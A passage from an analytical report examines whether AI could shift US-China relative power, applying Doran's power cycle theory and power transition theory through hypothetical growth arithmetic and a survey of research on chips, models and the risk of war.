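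Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. At market exchange rates, China's GDP came closest to America's in 2021, according to The Nightly's *US-China power struggle*. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in China, the Chinese economy has been the larger of the two since the 2010s. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* reports that China matched the United States in 2004 on the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), a standard measure that includes population, steel and soldiers.

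| Measure | China compared with the United States | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| CINC | Parity in 2004 | A power transition two decades ago |
| GDP at purchasing power parity | Larger since the 2010s | A completed transition, with China still gaining |
| GDP at market exchange rates | Closest in 2021 | No transition, and a possible peak around 2021 |

Each measure has weaknesses. The Strategy Bridge points out that the Soviet Union overtook the United States on the CINC in the late 1960s and was still ahead when it collapsed, which suggests that the index overweights size. At market exchange rates, China's economy can shrink relative to America's because the yuan weakens or American prices rise faster, even if China is producing more ships and missiles. Purchasing power parity avoids this problem but overstates China's ability to buy oil or advanced machinery abroad, where it pays world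 prices.

The market-rate figure also compares China only with the United States, while power cycle theory is about each state's share of the whole system. China's ratio to the United States and its share of the system can move in opposite directions. Suppose the United States has an economy of 100, China 75 and the other major powers together 75. If the United States grows to 120 and China to 87 while the others stand still, China falls from 75 to 72.5 percent of the American level, but its share of the total rises from 30 to about 31 percent. A peak relative to the United States in 2021 therefore does not establish a peak in China's power cycle.

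If China's share of power has peaked, China must have passed its first inflection point some years earlier, because a smoothly rising share has to slow before it stops rising. In that case, it passed that point without a major war, although Doran and Parsons found this kind of critical point more dangerous than a peak. China's greater assertiveness since about 2010 could be a milder version of the reaction they had in mind, but it could equally reflect China's awareness that it had become stronger.

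Agee presents the argument as an application of power transition theory, but the danger it describes is closer to the one in Doran's work. A government whose growth is faltering may turn to nationalism and confrontation abroad, which Agee calls the most dangerous response and perhaps the most likely. According to the essay in The American Interest, Chinese leaders have promised their people national greatness and may take more risks over Taiwan or the South China Sea if they come to believe that time is running out. Castro adds that the Communist Party's legitimacy rests on economic success and nationalism, so the party may depend too heavily on nationalism if the economy falters.

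This worry is plausible, but it does not require a critical point. Chinese citizens would notice fewer jobs and falling house prices whether or not China's share of world power had changed direction. A slump at home could therefore make Beijing more aggressive while China's relative power was still rising.

Doran's mechanism requires Chinese leaders to conclude that their country's rise is ending, and there is little sign that analysts in China think so. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China rises in an unstable world* (2026) surveys forecasts by Chinese scholars and finds that several treat China's rise as a key force changing the international system. Most of the forecasts give no dates and seem to look less than five years ahead. Over so short a period, a forecaster who missed a critical point would make only a small error, so some time could pass between a peak and the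 shock of recognizing it.

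## What AI could change between the United States and China

No published study seems to apply Doran's theory to AI. Some writers on AI and great-power rivalry start from the idea that uneven growth causes wars, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) traces back to Thucydides. Others start from power transition theory. Budak (2020) used it in a master's thesis on how AI might change the balance between the United States and China. The closest work to date is *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint posted with the American Political Science Association in August.

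The preprint's main point is that AI changes the sources of power. Earlier work tended to treat AI as one more capability, like a new weapon, or as an issue for a single sector. Power transition theory holds that a state's power comes from its population, economy and political capacity, and a technology used everywhere could affect all three. The argument is conceptual, with no estimate of how large the effects would be.

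The same starting point can also apply to Doran's theory, because the path of a state's share depends only on growth rates. Doran writes that when a single state grows faster than the system, it sets off changes on every other state's power cycle. He also describes the decline of the United States since its peak as slow and reversible through reform, so a technological revival would fit his theory, though the rest of the argument is inference.

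### The three-state example with AI added

Suppose that in year 10 of the earlier example, AI raises the growth rate of B, the leading state, from 1 percent a year to 3 percent. A, the rising state, still grows at 5 percent, and C, a small state, at 8. The arithmetic is again this report's, and the rates are not estimates for any real country. The table compares this case with a larger boost for B and with a boost for A. A and B are at parity when each has at least 80 percent of the other's capability.

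| Growth from year 10 | Yearly change in A's share just after year 10 (points) | A's share in year 20 (%) | A overtakes B | Years of parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | +0.90 | 47.8 | Year 21 | 15 to 26 |
| B rises to 3% | +0.44 | 43.0 | Year 32 | 20 to 43 |
| B rises to 5% | −0.02 | 38.4 | Never | None |
| A rises to 7% | +1.38 | 52.7 | Year 17 | 13 to 21 |

In power transition theory, the smaller boost to B postpones the danger, because A overtakes B eleven years later than it otherwise would. But parity starts only about five years later, and it lasts twice as long because A is now closing on B at half the speed. If each year of parity carries some risk of war, the delay also brings more years of risk. Only the larger boost removes the danger, by holding A at 65 percent of B's capability.

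Power cycle theory predicts trouble in year 10, because the boost that looks like a reprieve in the other theory is a shock in this one. A's yearly gain in share suddenly halves, so a government that had projected the old trend would be 4.6 percentage points below its projection ten years later. At the same time, B's losses slow unexpectedly from 0.99 points a year to 0.51. B's slowdown looks like the second inflection point, which Doran labels "hopes and illusions of the second wind". A now has reason to demand recognition quickly, while B has less reason to grant it.

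Doran's rule about targets identifies B in this case, because B's acceleration held A back. The rule becomes ambiguous with the larger boost, because B then grows exactly as fast as A, so the only state taking share from A is C, which had nothing to do with the change.

If AI favours the rising state instead, the two theories nearly agree. A overtakes B in year 17, four years early. A's share grows at an increasing rate until about year 16, so its first inflection point comes just before the transition. The pair therefore meets the combined condition that Houweling and Siccama considered sufficient for war. The faster overtaking also shortens the period of parity from eleven years to about seven.

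This reverse case exposes a gap in power cycle theory. By year 20, B's share is 5 points below its old trend line, a slightly larger forecast error than A's when AI favoured B. Yet B has no critical point in year 10 under the theory, because its decline was already speeding up and only speeds up further. If mistaken forecasts frighten governments, B's government would seem to have reason for alarm.

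### Is a jump in growth a critical point?

By Doran's definition, the boosts to B do create critical points for A. With the smaller boost, A's yearly gain is largest in year 10 instead of year 15, so A reaches its first inflection point five years earlier. With the larger boost, A's share stops rising, so A reaches its first inflection point and its peak at the same time. In the original example, these two points were fifty years apart, which gave A's government a long time to get used to slower gains.

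The definition is too easy to meet, though. A is already close to its inflection point in year 10, so a rise of only about 0.02 percentage points a year in B's growth rate would bring that point forward to year 10. No government could detect such a change, let alone panic about it. Doran's mechanism must depend on how badly the old forecast fails and how soon.

A large AI effect would strengthen the case for Doran's theory. If B's growth jumped to 3 percent, the ten-year error in A's straight-line forecast would be 28 times as large as in the original example, where it was too small to notice. Even if B's growth climbed evenly from 1 to 3 percent over ten years, A would end up 2.3 points below its forecast. So AI could produce the kind of bend in relative power that Doran's argument depends on and that ordinary industrial growth may rarely cause.

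The time scale is a more serious problem because Doran uses five-year averages, and the first figure after the jump would be only about one point below the old trend. He also thinks leaders respond more to the momentum of a trend than to single fluctuations, so a boost that faded after a few years should not count. An analyst might need a decade of data to tell a lasting change in the trend from a temporary one, and AI could change growth rates again in that time. The statistical tests on past wars therefore offer little guidance about a shift that happens within a few years.

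### Surprise and foresight

Doran's mechanism also requires surprise, but AI's effects on national power are widely forecast and discussed. If governments had already taken these forecasts into account, the change would not shock them.

But a widely discussed change can still surprise governments. The forecasts disagree about when AI will affect growth, by how much and in which country, so they give governments little guidance. A government may well assume that past trends will continue, as Doran expects.

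AI could pose a harder problem for the theory by changing expectations before it changes power. Chinese leaders might conclude from an American breakthrough, or from an intelligence report about one, that their country's rise was ending, even though its measured share of power had not changed. Doran allows that even a suspected critical point may lead to war. But if governments form their expectations from news about technology, analysts can no longer use the curve of relative power to predict when the danger will come.

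In preventive-war models, a commitment problem can lead to war without any surprise. A declining state might accept a bargain that reflected today's balance of power, but a rising state cannot bind itself to keep that bargain once it is stronger, so the declining state may prefer to fight now. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, used a model to show that war can result even when both sides know how power will shift over any number of periods. A slow shift can lead to war if it persists, and the war may come only after a delay.

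When AI lifts B's growth to 3 percent, this reasoning gives the opposite answer to Doran's. B declines more slowly, so it has less reason to attack, and A is still gaining on B, so it does better by waiting. A would have a preventive motive only if it expected AI to make B grow faster than A, and it would then want to act before the boost arrived. If AI favours A, B has the preventive motive. In these models, the danger comes before the change in power if states believe the forecast, whereas in Doran's theory it comes after.

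Doran himself rejects the case for preventive attack. He argues that a declining state faces such a long decline that there is never a right moment to strike, and that it has no good reason to assume the rising state is hostile. The first point is weaker for AI, because a rival about to acquire a decisive system would give the other side a deadline. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats this situation as a distinct phase of the competition, in which one state is on the cusp of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Among its recommendations is an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI. This recommendation is not evidence that either government plans an attack. CNAS also warns that AGI may arrive gradually, without anyone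 being able to observe the moment, in which case there would be no clear deadline.

### The gap in chips and models

Current evidence suggests that the United States leads China in AI itself, by a wide margin in computing power and a narrower one in models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to examine one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has roughly 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

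That compares two sites, but the gap between chipmakers is similarly lopsided. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as its American competitor Nvidia, in large part because of US export controls. A longer analysis by Epoch AI, the research group behind both comparisons, expects China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on, to ease considerably by 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold in 2026 to ninefold in 2028, which would cancel much of the improvement.

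*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, and points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. However, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's huge expansion of electricity supply could help it narrow the gap.

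None of these figures is a share of national power. A lag in months, in particular, may matter less than it appears to. Suppose AI adds 2 percentage points to annual growth in both countries but starts nine months later in one of them. That country's economy ends up about 1.5 percent smaller than it would have been without the delay, and then both grow at the same boosted rate. That loss would not noticeably bend a power cycle. For a noticeable bend, the lag would have to keep growing, or one country would have to get much more out of AI than the other.

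The shortage of chips could have such an effect, because a country that can copy a model within months still needs computing power to run it for hundreds of millions of workers. The gap in chips is therefore probably a better guide to future growth than the gap in models, though chips are only an input to growth.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the most developed argument for measuring the diffusion of a technology, meaning how widely a country's firms and institutions adopt it, rather than its invention. *The Next Phase Of Power Transitions* (2025) summarises the theory in Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Under this theory, the advantage from a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, depends on diffusion, and power does not simply go to the country that invents it. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) extends the argument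 to armed forces through the history of electricity, whose military effects were broad but slow to arrive.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view of the timing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that the speed at which people and organisations change limits how fast AI's effects can arrive. CNAS likewise holds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and influence at a cost that compares well with the alternatives, and might sometimes fail to do so. CNAS also lists loss of control over the systems and political upheaval at home among the ways AGI could alter the balance, and both could weaken the country that developed it first.

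If AI's effects arrive only as fast as businesses adopt it, AI would bend the power cycles gradually, and the sudden step in the example is exaggerated. It would also be unclear which country's growth would benefit more. China could trail in frontier models and still gain more if its factories adopted good-enough models faster.

The bend would also be hard to measure. CSET (2021), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, expects AI to add new elements of national power and change the importance of existing ones. If so, an index of national power would need new indicators, perhaps including computing power. Changing the indicators has moved critical points before, including the American peak.

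In Doran's account of Germany before 1914, Russia slowed Germany's rise simply by growing. Export controls, by contrast, are a deliberate American policy, and China's leaders can blame them if China's share of power stalls while it is short of chips, whatever the real cause. Controls on a key technology may also slow a rising power more effectively than the alliances Doran criticised, but the better they work, the more obvious it is that China would hold the United States responsible.

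### The case for peaceful change

In *Understanding change in times of crises*, He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) write that the relative decline of the United States seems inevitable. They think nuclear deterrence and weapons that favour the defender will keep its rivalry with China from becoming a war between the two countries, although they do not rule out large wars elsewhere, or even one over Taiwan. Smaller states are also less willing than in earlier eras to line up behind a great power.

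On AI, He and colleagues expect power to spread to companies and other private actors, which an index that counts only states would not measure. They concede that their conclusion could fail if one great power monopolised a foolproof offensive capability, but consider this unlikely soon because advanced technologies spread so fast. Chinese models trail American ones by a fairly short time, which supports this view, although the large gap in chips counts against it. A mistaken belief in such a capability could also undermine their conclusion. As they point out, European leaders before 1914 wrongly thought that new military technology favoured whoever attacked first, and this contributed to the First World War.

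Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, goes further and argues that a narrower gap makes war less likely. *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Jia, 2026) introduces a translation of Yan's summary of the argument. As Chinese and American forces become more equal, Yan expects an intense arms race but also stronger mutual deterrence. Rivals of similar strength tend to adopt similar strategies, so they are less likely to misread each other. He cites the Cold War as a precedent, and considers its early years more dangerous than the period after the Soviet Union reached a rough balance with the United States.

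This is nearly the reverse of power transition theory, in which parity is the dangerous condition. The Cold War is only one case, and parity may not have been the cause, because the two superpowers also built secure nuclear forces and negotiated arms control agreements as the balance evened out. Still, the Cold War shows that two hostile states can spend many years near military parity without fighting each other directly.

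Yan's forecast assumes that China will keep closing the gap until 2035. If AI raised American growth enough to stop that, his reasoning implies that the danger would increase. He writes that the stronger side in an unequal rivalry tends to seek a quick victory, and that Donald Trump dared to use risky economic pressure because the gap with China was still large. Doran would also worry about an AI boost to the leading state, but he would expect the trouble to come from a disappointed China, while Yan would expect it to come from an overconfident United States.

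Yan also predicts that by 2035 the two governments may agree on rules for AI, which they would then promote to other countries, as Washington and Moscow once did with nuclear non-proliferation. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.
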